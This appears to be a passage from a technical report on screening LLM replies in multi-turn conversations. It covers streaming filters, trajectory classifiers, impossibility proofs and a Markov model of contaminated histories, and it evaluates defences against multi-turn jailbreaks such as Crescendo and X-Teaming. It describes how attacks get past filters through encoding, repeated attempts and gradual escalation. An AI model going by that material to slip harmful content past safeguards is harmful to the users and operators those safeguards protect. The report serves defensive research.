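Instead of blocking a reply because of its precursor score, the application could store it and send the next one to a more careful classifier, as Anthropic's cascade does with suspicious exchanges. A false alarm would then use some extra computing time rather than deny the user an answer. However, the precursor would stay in the history, so this approach relies on catching the harmful reply it leads to.

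### Filters that label unfinished text

Developers of a streaming filter have to decide when an unfinished reply becomes unsafe, and that choice determines whether the filter can learn anything about the precursors of harmful content.

Qwen3Guard's streaming version is trained to find the token at which a reply becomes unsafe. To label the training data, the Qwen Team cut each unsafe reply after every token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a judge model then read only the text up to the cut and had to decide whether it was already unsafe, ignoring what might come next. The first token to meet both conditions marked the boundary, and everything after it received the reply's unsafe or controversial label.

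The procedure uses a judge because models sometimes write harmful continuations to harmless openings. These are the openings that act as precursors, so the procedure labels precursors safe. This makes sense for a filter that interrupts replies, for the same reason that Anthropic's probe has to tolerate harmless prefixes.

StreamGuard forecasts how harmful the finished reply will be, so it can give "Let's go through it line by line" a high score when Qwen3Guard gives it a low one. Of these filters, StreamGuard comes closest to detecting precursors, but its forecast ends with the current reply. To cover a multi-turn jailbreak, a developer would also have to simulate the user's next messages. They would then have to compare the conversations that follow the actual reply with those that follow a neutral one, because a high forecast alone could reflect the user's request rather than the reply's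 effect.

Simulation also tends to miss small risks. If 1% of an opening's possible continuations are harmful, all 16 continuations in StreamGuard's training sample will be harmless 85% of the time, so the filter will usually learn that the opening carries no risk. Missing a risk that small is acceptable for a single reply, but several precursors that each raise the risk a little could together raise it enough to matter.

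Checking a reply many times makes a false positive more likely. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), as in most tests of streaming filters, a reply counts as unsafe if the filter raises an alarm at any point. With a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token and independent errors, a harmless reply of 500 tokens would trigger an alarm 4.9% of the time. Qwen3Guard therefore requires two unsafe tokens in a row, and Anthropic's probe uses a running average of its scores.

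*SentGuard* (2026) judges whole sentences instead of single tokens. It checks each sentence while the model writes the next, and shows the user only text that it has checked. The paper reports that it detected unsafe content within fewer sentences than the other filters tested.

Even so, no streaming filter can use text that doesn't exist yet. *FreoStream* (2026) says this causes filters both to block sensitive but acceptable text and to miss jailbreaks. In about 86% of the 813 harmful replies from the StreamGuard test, Qwen3Guard first raised an alarm in the sentence that human annotators had marked. Models' written reasoning was harder to screen, and Qwen3Guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases. These limits are another reason to check the complete reply again before storing it.

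### Judging the course of a conversation

Another approach is to track how a conversation changes from message to message, rather than judge each message alone. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) turned each message into a list of numbers representing its words or meaning, so that a conversation became a path through a many-dimensional space. They measured features of the path such as its total length, how directly it went from start to finish, and how long it kept moving in one direction. They then used simple classifiers to predict from these measurements whether an attack would succeed.

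The data consisted of 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four open models from 2024 and 2025, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded. The classifiers initially reached an AUROC of 0.991, mostly by learning to tell short conversations from long ones. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen successful attack higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Each attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks ran for all eight.

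Ozmen and Majumdar found this flaw themselves and removed it by comparing only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and to 0.61 with only the first two turns. Llama Guard 4, Meta's content filter, scored 0.49 when they withheld the last two of the six turns. This is expected because the overtly harmful content tends to come at the end, but it means the path contains some information before there is overtly harmful content for a filter to detect.

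The information is too weak to justify blocking replies. The best version flagged attacks that went on to succeed 32% of the time, while the success rate for all attacks in the comparison was 22%. It caught 68% of the successful attacks but also flagged about 40% of the failed ones.

Requiring six turns also removed most of the attacks that a filter needs to stop. The paper's percentages imply that about 640 of roughly 5,200 successful attacks remained, so the early-warning result applies only to the slowest eighth. Every conversation was an attack, so the experiment can't show how often an ordinary chat would trigger the alarm. A student who moves steadily deeper into one subject might follow a similar path.

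The paper proposes using a path score to adjust the sensitivity of a content filter as the conversation progresses. That fits the evidence better than using the score alone. A further difficulty for a re-entry filter is that an alarm about the whole path doesn't identify a reply to remove. The application could respond by checking the next replies more strictly or by clearing the history.

### What impossibility results rule out

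Mathematical work has shown that, under certain assumptions, no filter can catch everything. How much this matters for a real application depends on how well those assumptions fit it.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider filters that judge the meaning of a model's output. They start with programs, because models can write them. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but checking what an unfamiliar program will do on a real computer is still difficult.

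Their main proof extends the problem of the coded story to every reversible code. Suppose a model can translate its answer into any such code, and the user may know how to translate it back. Any harmless-looking output could then be an encoded forbidden text. A filter without information about the code that must block every encoded version of a forbidden text can be consistent only by allowing everything or blocking everything.

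This proof assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes and that the filter reads only the output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read input and output together, as exchange classifiers do. There is also some evidence that attackers get less accurate answers when they use disguises. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. More capable models may lose less accuracy.

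Glukhov and colleagues also discuss harmful content that a user assembles from acceptable parts. A filter that judges one output at a time can't prevent this if the user collects the parts in separate conversations. The user does have to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. This is trivial for exercise 5, since the lines of a solution follow in order, but for dangerous technical work, knowing how to assemble the parts may be most of what the user lacks.

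*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filtering even when the filter can read both the prompt and the answer. The proof for prompts uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can create quickly but that take a fixed amount of computation to open. A model with enough computing time can open the puzzle and follow the instruction inside, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the puzzle from an innocent prompt. For outputs, the paper proves that for any language model, there is an altered model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the altered model's harmful answers from the original model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

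Both proofs assume that time-lock puzzles are secure, which cryptographers generally believe. They show only that models with this property can exist. Ball and colleagues concede that their constructions are contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in computer security have later led to real thefts. The results therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't measure any actual filter's recall. They also apply only to filters without access to the model's internals. Probes have that access, so the proofs don't cover them, but this doesn't show that probes are reliable.

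None of these proofs applies to the tutor's promise to show everything it knows, because the promise contains no hidden forbidden text. It is hard to detect because harmless conversations contain the same words.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating filtering as a security problem, with controls on who can use a system and monitoring of what they do. The tutor's operator could let verified teachers see full solutions and apply the strict filter only to students. Teachers would then not have answers blocked by mistake, and the operator could focus on the accounts where a full solution does harm.

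## Estimating what screening can prevent, and designing a test of it

An operator can use a small model of a conversation to estimate, from a filter's recall, how many conversations will show a user harmful text. Recall alone isn't enough for this estimate. This model also separates the harm the filter prevents by blocking replies from the further harm it prevents by keeping them out of the history.

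### A conversation with two states

In the model, the conversation history is either clean or contaminated, and every conversation starts clean. While the history is clean, each turn produces an overtly harmful reply with probability p and a precursor reply with probability a. Once the application stores a precursor, the history is contaminated, and each later reply is overtly harmful with probability q. For the homework tutor, p is the chance of a full solution when nothing the tutor wrote earlier encourages one, and q is the chance after it has promised to show everything it knows. The dynamic is self-reinforcing if q is greater than p. The evidence that it is greater is good in ordinary tasks but thin in jailbreaks.

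The filter catches a share r₂ of overtly harmful replies and a share r₁ of precursors. A re-entry filter replaces whatever it catches with neutral text, so a caught reply doesn't change the state of the history. Three probabilities describe what gets past the filter on a single turn:

p′ = p(1 − r₂), a′ = a(1 − r₁), q′ = q(1 − r₂)

A conversation of n turns can avoid delivering harm in two ways. Nothing may get past the filter on any turn, which has probability (1 − p′ − a′)ⁿ. Or nothing gets past it for k − 1 turns, a precursor slips through on turn k, and no harmful reply slips through on the remaining n − k turns. Adding up the second possibility for every k gives

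P(no harm delivered) = (1 − p′ − a′)ⁿ + a′ × Σ (1 − p′ − a′)ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − q′)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where Σ means the sum over k from 1 to n.

For a display-only filter, the only change to the formula is that a′ becomes a + p × r₂, because the harmful replies the filter catches contaminate later turns just as a precursor would. The filter's recall on precursors drops out of the formula because every precursor stays in the history.

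This example uses the invented values p = 0.02, a = 0.5, q = 0.30 and n = 5. They describe a determined attacker, since half of all replies to a clean history are precursors. Without a filter, the first term is 0.48⁵, or about 0.025, and the second is about 0.324. Their sum, 0.350, is the chance of no harm, so 65.0% of conversations deliver at least one harmful reply.

| Filter | Recall on overt harm (r₂) | Recall on precursors (r₁) | Conversations that deliver harm |
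|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 65.0% |
| Display-only | 0.9 | Makes no difference | 9.4% |
| Re-entry | 0.9 | 0 | 9.2% |
| Re-entry | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.2% |
| Re-entry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3% |

Direct blocking accounts for most of the improvement. The display-only filter lowers the figure by almost 56 percentage points, and keeping the caught text out of the history lowers it by only another 0.15 points. This second reduction is small because precursors are 25 times as common as overt harm while the history is clean. By the fifth turn, only about 5% of unfiltered conversations still have a clean history, so removing an overtly harmful reply seldom makes much difference.

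A filter that also catches 90% of precursors brings the figure down to 2.3%. This gain does come from keeping precursors out of the history, since the same classifier in a display-only filter would leave the figure at 9.4%. A filter is unlikely to catch that many precursors, though, because each reply can score below its threshold while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe, as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes. If the filter catches only 20% of them, most of the gain disappears.

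If only overtly harmful text contaminates the history (a = 0), harm reaches the user in 9.6% of conversations without a filter, 1.5% with a display-only filter and 1.0% with a re-entry filter. Keeping the history clean therefore removes about a third of the harm that remains after direct blocking. If q is no higher than p, both filters give 1.0%, and a clean history adds no benefit. The extra benefit of a re-entry filter depends on whether it catches the replies that drive the effect.

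### Where the assumptions could fail

The two-state model is a simple Markov chain, in which the chances on the next turn depend only on the current state. Such chains can fit real conversations. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted one to how models change their answers to maths questions over several turns. The chain's predictions of accuracy at turn 10 were off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. That chain was fitted to real answers, however, and an operator would have to estimate p, a and q for its own application before relying on any of the percentages above.

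In the model, each harmful reply independently has a 10% chance of getting past the filter. Real misses probably cluster. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same attack twice against an undefended model and found that it tended to succeed on the same requests (a correlation of 0.62). In the same study, a filter model cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past it in 19% of attempts. A recall of 90% may be an average over attacks that the filter nearly always stops and others that it often misses.

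In an extreme case, the filter might recognise everything in 90% of conversations and nothing in the other 10%. Harm would then reach the user in 10% × 65.0% = 6.5% of conversations, which is lower than the 9.2% in the table. But an attacker who found one of the filter's blind spots could return to it and succeed 65% of the time.

A fixed q is also doubtful. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1%. Risk can therefore fall as well as rise between turns, though the user's messages also changed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the model's earlier replies. At least one unsafe reply appeared in 71.6% of conversations, compared with about 87% if the three turns had been independent, so unsafe replies were concentrated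 in some conversations.

The risk may also keep growing after the first precursor, as the error rate did when Sinha and colleagues planted more mistakes in the history. The two-state model leaves this out because it treats all contaminated histories as equally risky. Suppose q doubles from 0.30 to 0.60 once a contaminated history also contains an overtly harmful reply. Harmful replies then reach the user in 11.9% of conversations with a display-only filter, but still 9.2% with the re-entry filter. The benefit of a clean history grows from 0.15 to 2.7 percentage points, so the two-state model may understate it considerably.

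Other evidence suggests that the model overstates the benefit, because neutral text may not restore a clean history. *When Interpretations Persist* (2026) examined 117 errors by an assistant that stores written interpretations of what people look at in videos. Correcting the most relevant stored entry fixed 41.0% of the errors and deleting it fixed 25.6%, but rewriting it as neutral text of similar length fixed only 11.1%. The assistant could still draw on two other entries, just as a chat model could still draw on the user's messages.

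For agents, part of the contamination may lie outside the conversation. If the tutor has saved a worked solution to a file, replacing its reply doesn't remove the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that cleaning the history hurts in such cases. The agent then has no record of the mistake it needs to undo.

Finally, the model counts a conversation as a failure after one harmful reply and ignores any later ones. With the invented values, an unfiltered conversation delivers 0.98 harmful replies on average, compared with 0.10 for either a display-only filter or a re-entry filter that misses precursors. Neither the failure rate nor the average number of harmful replies accounts for how much damage each reply can do, although one complete answer about a dangerous subject could matter more than ten vague ones.

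### What happens over many conversations

Attackers can open new chats, which raises their chance of success above the 2.3% for a single conversation. Over 50 independent conversations, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − 0.0228)⁵⁰, or about 68%. With the display-only filter, it is above 99%.

Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply even without a clever attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. According to their stricter judge, none of the requests succeeded when sent once, but half succeeded at least once when sent 100 times with the same wording.

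The 68% figure is based on the assumption that every conversation carries the same risk. Suppose instead that one request in ten succeeds 22.8% of the time and the others never do. The average is still 2.3%, but the chance that at least one of 50 conversations succeeds on a randomly chosen request is only about 10%, because repeated attempts help only with the vulnerable requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by giving each request its own success rate. They assume that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average rate is α / (α + β), and the chance that all N attempts on one request fail is the product of

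(β + j) / (α + β + j)

for j from 0 to N − 1. The factors get closer to 1 as j grows, because a request that has already failed many times is probably a hard one. With α = 0.5 and β = 21.4, the average is again 2.3%, but the chance of success within 50 conversations is about 45% instead of 68%.

This method used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that an attack that did worse than another on the first try could overtake it by the fifteenth. A safety test should report how the success rate grows with the number of conversations, because the ranking of two filters could also change as that number increases.

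The combined risk also has an upper limit that doesn't require independence. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and *TRACE* (2026) uses this to bound the risk over a long conversation. Ten conversations with an average risk of 2.28% can't have a combined risk above 22.8%. For 50 conversations the limit is 114%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

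These calculations fail if attackers learn something that raises the risk per conversation. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that a defence may stay broken once someone has broken it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a simulation in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, after which attackers progress as though there were no safeguards. In the two-state model, such a jailbreak would raise the risk from 2.3% to 65.0% per conversation, and two conversations would give an attacker an 88% chance of success.

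### A test with five arms

Experimenters could measure how much of a filter's benefit comes from the clean history by randomly assigning conversations to five versions (arms) of the same application.

| Arm | What the user sees after a block | What the application stores | What the arm helps to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Nothing is blocked | Every original reply | The risk without screening |
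| Display-only | A notice | The original reply | Direct blocking, by comparison with no filter |
| Re-entry, neutral text | The same notice | Neutral text | The clean history, by comparison with display-only |
| Re-entry, refusal | The same notice | A refusal | The refusal's wording, by comparison with neutral text |
| Random replacement | The same notice | The original reply, then neutral text in place of the next acceptable reply | Whether replacing any reply would work as well |

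The random-replacement arm tests whether the benefit comes from removing harmful text in particular. A jailbreak that develops over several messages may depend on continuity, so replacing any reply could disrupt it. If as little harm reaches the user in this arm as in the neutral-text arm, the benefit doesn't come from removing harmful text. The control is imperfect because the user can see an acceptable reply that the model no longer has. This could confuse the model more than a real re-entry filter would, making random replacement look more effective than it is.

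All four filtered arms need the same classifier, version, threshold and kind of input. If an exchange classifier reads the stored history, its input will contain the harmful text in the display-only arm and a notice in the re-entry arm, which may change how it scores the next reply. The experimenters can avoid this by always giving it the original transcript. They should also switch off any rule that lowers the threshold after a block, because the number of blocks will differ between arms.

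Attackers need time to adapt to each arm. An attack developed against a display-only filter may fail against a re-entry filter because it depends on text that the filter removes, even though a small change would make it work again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to each of 12 well-known defences broke them fully or substantially. In the five-arm test, attackers should know how their arm treats blocked replies and practise on it before the measured conversations begin. Each human attacker should work on only one arm, because experience from one carries over to the next.

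The arms must also allow the same number of turns, retries and new chats. When Nguyen's team changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna, another small open model, the attack that had led by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind. The change also reduced the number of separate searches that one attack could run, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

A useful second test would be to replay recorded user messages in every arm, as Li and colleagues did with ordinary tasks. If screening helped in the replays but not against live attackers, that would suggest the attackers had found a way around it.

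### Judging without knowing the arm

The judges should read what the user saw, without learning which arm it came from. The four filtered arms show identical notices, so judges can't use the notices to tell those arms apart. The arm without a filter has no notices, but the experimenters can hide this by showing the judge each reply, from every arm, without the rest of the conversation. Some replies are harmful only in context, so a second judge should score the full conversations.

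The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than anything else in the experiment. In one of the comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of attacks as successful, while a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected replies had only translated the request back into English. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would be especially unsuitable here, because it could count the notice as a success.

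*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging the same replies and found that the choice of method could change which model looked safer. A judge treats the arms alike only if it makes the same kind of mistake in each, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that one judge's error rates can differ between systems. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations in one arm and 3% in another, that creates a gap of about 0.9 points, six times the difference between the display-only and re-entry filters in the two-state model. People therefore need to check a sample of verdicts from each arm, and more than one person should check each reply, because human raters can disagree. When Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, asked 27 doctors to rate chatbot replies, the correlation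 between two doctors' ratings of the same reply was only 0.41.

### The cost to ordinary users

Ordinary conversations should also go through all five arms, because attack conversations can't show how the filter affects people who have done nothing wrong. Mistaken blocks are too rare to study by waiting for them, since a filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would block about ten of 10,000 acceptable replies. The experimenters can instead force a block on selected acceptable replies and compare what happens next.

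The blocks should include replies that the user is about to refer to. If a student writes "Make it shorter" after a mistaken block, the model has nothing to shorten, though she may lose nothing if she asks about a different exercise instead. Huang and colleagues used a labelling scheme that is suited to finding these replies. It separates messages that make sense alone from those that build on earlier turns, and records whether each reference is to the user's own words or to the model's.

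For each arm, the experimenters can measure the quality of the next answer, how often the user has to repeat something, and how often the model refuses an acceptable request. The last measure matters most in the arm that stores refusals, since a refusal in the history may lead to more refusals. The experimenters should report results separately for messages that depend on a blocked reply.

### How many conversations the test needs

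A common rule for comparing two rates, x and y, gives the number of conversations per arm as

7.85 × [x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)] / (x − y)²

This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). The table applies the rule to the unrounded rates from the model.

| Comparison | Rates | Conversations per arm |
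|---|---|---|
| Re-entry with r₁ = 0 and with r₁ = 0.9 | 9.2% and 2.3% | 173 |
| Display-only and re-entry, if q doubles after stored overt harm | 11.9% and 9.2% | 2,050 |
| Display-only and re-entry with r₁ = 0.2 | 9.4% and 8.2% | 9,900 |
| Display-only and re-entry with r₁ = 0 | 9.4% and 9.2% | 580,000 |

With a few hundred conversations per arm, a team could easily show that a filter works but learn almost nothing about whether the clean history helps. If such a test found no significant difference between the two filters in the last row, that would not show they are equally good. The team should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the results rule out a difference that large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance and compares two samples from the same model to see how large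 a difference can arise by chance. The team could make the same comparison by running the display-only arm twice.

Even 173 conversations per arm is a minimum, because the rule treats conversations as independent, and those about the same request or by the same attacker tend to turn out alike. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty, that are 40 to 60% too small. If the same were true of this experiment, it would need between 2.8 and 6.3 times as many conversations, or roughly 480 to 1,080 per arm. Using the same requests in every arm reduces the number needed, because differences between easy and hard requests then partly cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both adjustments, and *evalci* (2026), a software library, can estimate sample sizes by simulation when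 results are correlated.

A test with five arms also involves several comparisons, and each one can produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among the four comparisons in the table of arms raises the required sample size from 173 to about 246. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a statistical model that can compare all the arms at once.

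### Starting the comparison at the first block

Nobody is likely to run 580,000 conversations per arm, and most of them would be uninformative because the display-only and re-entry arms are identical until the filter blocks something. It would be more efficient to wait for the first block, copy the conversation, and continue one copy under each design. This would also give a fair measure of how often harm follows a first breach. Comparing only the conversations that reach a breach in each arm would be unfair, because the arms might differ in which conversations get that far.

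Suppose the filter in the two-state model blocks an overtly harmful reply on the first turn. Over the next four turns, the display-only copy delivers harm 11.5% of the time and the re-entry copy 6.6%. Detecting that difference takes about 540 copies per design. Only 1.8% of first replies are both harmful and blocked, so the experimenters would need to generate about 30,000 first replies, but each takes only one call to the model.

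They can do still better by counting the overtly harmful replies the model writes, including those the filter catches. At least one such reply occurs in 76.0% of the display-only copies and 52.2% of the re-entry copies, a difference that takes only about 60 copies per design to detect. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies rare events another way, by drawing samples from a model that produces harm more often and then correcting for the difference. So far its method covers only single-turn questions, and extending it to conversations would require a model of how users respond.

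Weilnhammer's team has already used branching in about 500 simulated conversations between vulnerable users and chatbots released in 2024 and 2025. In each conversation, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. They kept this reply in one copy of the conversation and replaced it with a safer rewrite in another. A language model playing the user then continued both copies. Later replies scored an average of 0.41 points lower after the rewrite, and the difference did not clearly fade over five turns.

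That result suggests that correcting one reply can have a lasting effect, but the simulated user also read the rewrite. The improvement could have come from the user's calmer messages, in which case hiding the original reply from the user would have been enough. The rewrite also showed the model an example of good behaviour, which neutral text doesn't. A test of re-entry would need to show the user the same notice in both copies of the conversation. A human attacker who continued both copies would remember the first, so the experimenters would have to give the copies to different people or use automated attackers.

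A branching experiment measures how much a clean history helps after a block, but blocks on a clean history may be rare. To estimate the effect on the overall rate, the operator has to multiply the measured effect by how often such blocks occur in its own traffic. In the example, the 4.9-point difference applies to 1.8% of conversations, so first-turn blocks lower the overall rate by about 0.09 points.

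## What published tests of multi-turn defences found

Published tests of multi-turn defences usually compare a model with the complete defence to the same model undefended. If attacks succeed less often, the defence may have blocked harmful replies, made the attacker's feedback less useful, or changed what the model read on later turns. Only the third effect would support screening replies before they re-enter the context, so it matters what a defence changes as well as how much it lowers the attack success rate.

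### D-Judge and the attacker's feedback

Many automated attacks include a judge, a language model that scores how close each reply comes to the forbidden content. The attacking program uses the score to decide whether to revise its last message, move on to the next one or stop. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that makes these scores misleading.

D-Judge rewrites every reply before it reaches the user, so that it sounds more harmful but keeps its meaning. For example, if an automated attack on the homework tutor gets the reply "You might start by multiplying out the bracket," D-Judge could change it to "Multiply out the bracket." The attacker's judge may wrongly count the firmer wording as progress towards a full solution. The attack then builds on a message that didn't work, or stops because it appears to have succeeded. A second model checks that the two versions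 mean the same, and if they don't, the rewriter tries again up to five times.

D-Judge keeps the meaning of a reply the same, so unlike a safe rewrite, it doesn't remove forbidden content. If the tutor writes out a full solution, the user still gets it.

D-Judge disrupts a loop that runs through the attacker, who reads each reply before writing the next message. In this loop, the model's replies (the r's) affect the attacker's later messages (the u's), whereas in the self-reinforcing dynamic they affect the model's own later replies.

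Gong and colleagues don't specify whether the model receives its original reply or the rewritten one on the next turn. Their formulas show it receiving only the current message. If the attacking program keeps the history, the model must receive the rewrite, because the program never has the original. If the server keeps the history, the model could receive either. The rewrites would probably make the model more compliant, since they remove the hesitation from its earlier replies. The D-Judge results are therefore not evidence that a clean history helps.

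In the main test, Gong's team used five automated multi-turn attacks to try to get GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to fulfil 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The attackers' judge was also GPT-4o. The team counted an attack as successful if the model's original reply was harmful when the attack stopped. The table gives attack success rates in percent for D-Judge and two of the other defences compared.

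| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | Neural barrier function | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8 | 54.7 | 75.5 | 12.0 |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5 | 54.1 | 64.2 | 6.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1 | 20.1 | 28.9 | 2.5 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1 | 15.1 | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| X-Teaming | 73.0 | 58.0 | 64.8 | 17.0 |
| Average | 58.3 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 8.6 |

Part of this improvement comes from attackers that stop too soon. X-Teaming, in which several language models plan and revise the attack together, normally stops when its judge gives the highest score. When it continued past that point, it succeeded 30.8% of the time instead of 17.0%. All the attackers were programs, and a person reading the replies would probably notice that "Multiply out the bracket" isn't a full solution.

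D-Judge also worked on newer models, cutting X-Teaming's success rate from 11.0% to 2.6% against GPT-5.4 and from 60.4% to 7.6% against Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 without a defence was harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o with D-Judge. But D-Judge was less effective when the attacker used a newer judge. In a test with a different scoring scale, it cut X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o did the scoring, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 did. D-Judge's advantage may shrink as attackers switch to better judges.

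The researchers also warned the attacker's judge that replies might have been rewritten, so that the attacker could adapt. X-Teaming still succeeded only 17.0% of the time against D-Judge, compared with 72.2% without it. They acknowledge that the defence is unlikely to help against attacks prepared without feedback from the defended system.

How much the defence worsens replies for ordinary users depends on the task. Scores barely changed on a test of following precise instructions. On MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversations out of 10, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.34, and the writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25. MT-Bench may exaggerate the loss, because D-Judge was trained to influence this kind of grader. However, the rewriter's instructions also tell it to remove warnings and hedges, which could mislead someone asking about medicines. Neither test was designed to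 measure that risk.

Rewriting takes 5.4 milliseconds per token, and an ordinary reply needs 1.5 attempts on average. So rewriting a 300-token reply would add about 2.4 seconds, plus the time to check its meaning.

One experiment comes close to testing re-entry. X-Teaming became much less successful when D-Judge rewrote only the model's first reply. This suggests that changing one early reply can affect everything after it, but the rewrite may have worked entirely through the attacker's judge rather than through the model's context. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing the rewrite to the judge and the original to the model, then swapping them.

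Gong's team also tried D-Judge on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful replies. On average, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time against circuit breakers alone and 3.0% against both defences. Crescendo succeeded 18.9% of the time against circuit breakers alone, far below the 54.2% that Bullwinkel's team reported for the same model and attack. The two teams used different requests and versions of the attack, so neither figure measures a fixed property of the defence.

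### Keeping the conversation inside a safe region

The neural barrier function in the table comes from Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), who treat a conversation as a system whose state changes over time, much as an engineer would treat a robot. In control engineering, a barrier function h assigns each state x a number h(x), which is at least 0 if the state is safe. A controller predicts the state that each action would lead to and rejects any action that would make h negative. If every step passes this check, the system stays in the safe region.

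For the homework tutor, the state could be the share of the solution that the student has seen, and the safe region could be any share up to half. The filter would allow a second line of working but not a fourth. In a real conversation nobody can define the state or the boundary so simply, so a neural network has to learn them from examples. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the learned boundary and the predictions of the next state are.

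Gong's team found that this approach lowered the average attack success rate only from 58.3% to 50.2%. Temporal Context Awareness, another defence that tracks risk across turns, lowered it to 54.2%. Qwen3Guard, which the team classifies as a single-turn filter, did better than either. Access to the earlier conversation evidently doesn't make up for a weaker classifier. These results come from a rival team, though it used the original settings for each defence.

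The comparison didn't measure how much the barrier function hindered ordinary users or test it against attacks adapted to it. It also evaluated the barrier function as a way to detect unsafe turns and didn't separately test what the model read afterwards.

### THRD carries a warning forward

Some defences use the model's replies as evidence about where a conversation is going. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks, each a prompt to a language model. The first rates the user's new message for risk from 1 to 5. The second judges whether the conversation as a whole looks malicious. The third judges whether the model's reply might help someone do harm later, even if it complies with the policy. To save time, this check runs only when the other signs are suspicious or the conversation is well advanced.

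The verdict on a reply affects the next turn. The risk score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω

where R is the rating of the new message and Ω combines the previous verdicts on the conversation and the reply. The bracket falls from 1 to 0 as R rises from 1 to 5, so earlier evidence counts most when the new message looks harmless. The score gets an extra penalty if it keeps rising over consecutive turns. The model answers normally if the score is 2 or lower, answers under safety instructions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, the system refuses every later message too.

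Suppose the student asks for another line of exercise 5, and the first check rates the message 3. If no earlier check found a problem, the score is 3 and the tutor gives a cautious answer. If the third check flagged the tutor's previous reply and this raises Ω to 1.4 (an assumed value), the score is 3 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 3.7 and the tutor refuses.

By then the flagged reply has already reached the student. THRD makes the system more likely to flag the next message, but Ma and colleagues describe no step that removes the flagged reply from the history.

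The tests used two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attacks were X-Teaming and Tempest, which explores many branches of a conversation. They succeeded 73% to 100% of the time without a defence, depending on the model and the set of requests, and 0.2% to 4.0% of the time with THRD.

Ma's team also tested the defence with parts removed one at a time. They used X-Teaming to attack Llama-3-8B on HarmBench, where the attack succeeded 86.7% of the time with no defence.

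| Version of THRD | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.59% |
| Without the rule that one refusal is permanent | 5.15% |
| Without the check on replies | 17.07% |
| Without the check on the new message | 25.37% |
| Without the check on the whole conversation | 26.07% |
| Without the checks on replies and the whole conversation | 33.30% |

Removing the check on replies raised the attack success rate by more than 15 percentage points, so the replies evidently contained information that the other two checks missed. This supports reading the model's replies when screening a conversation, but it doesn't show that the replies caused the later harm, because they stayed in the conversation history in every version.

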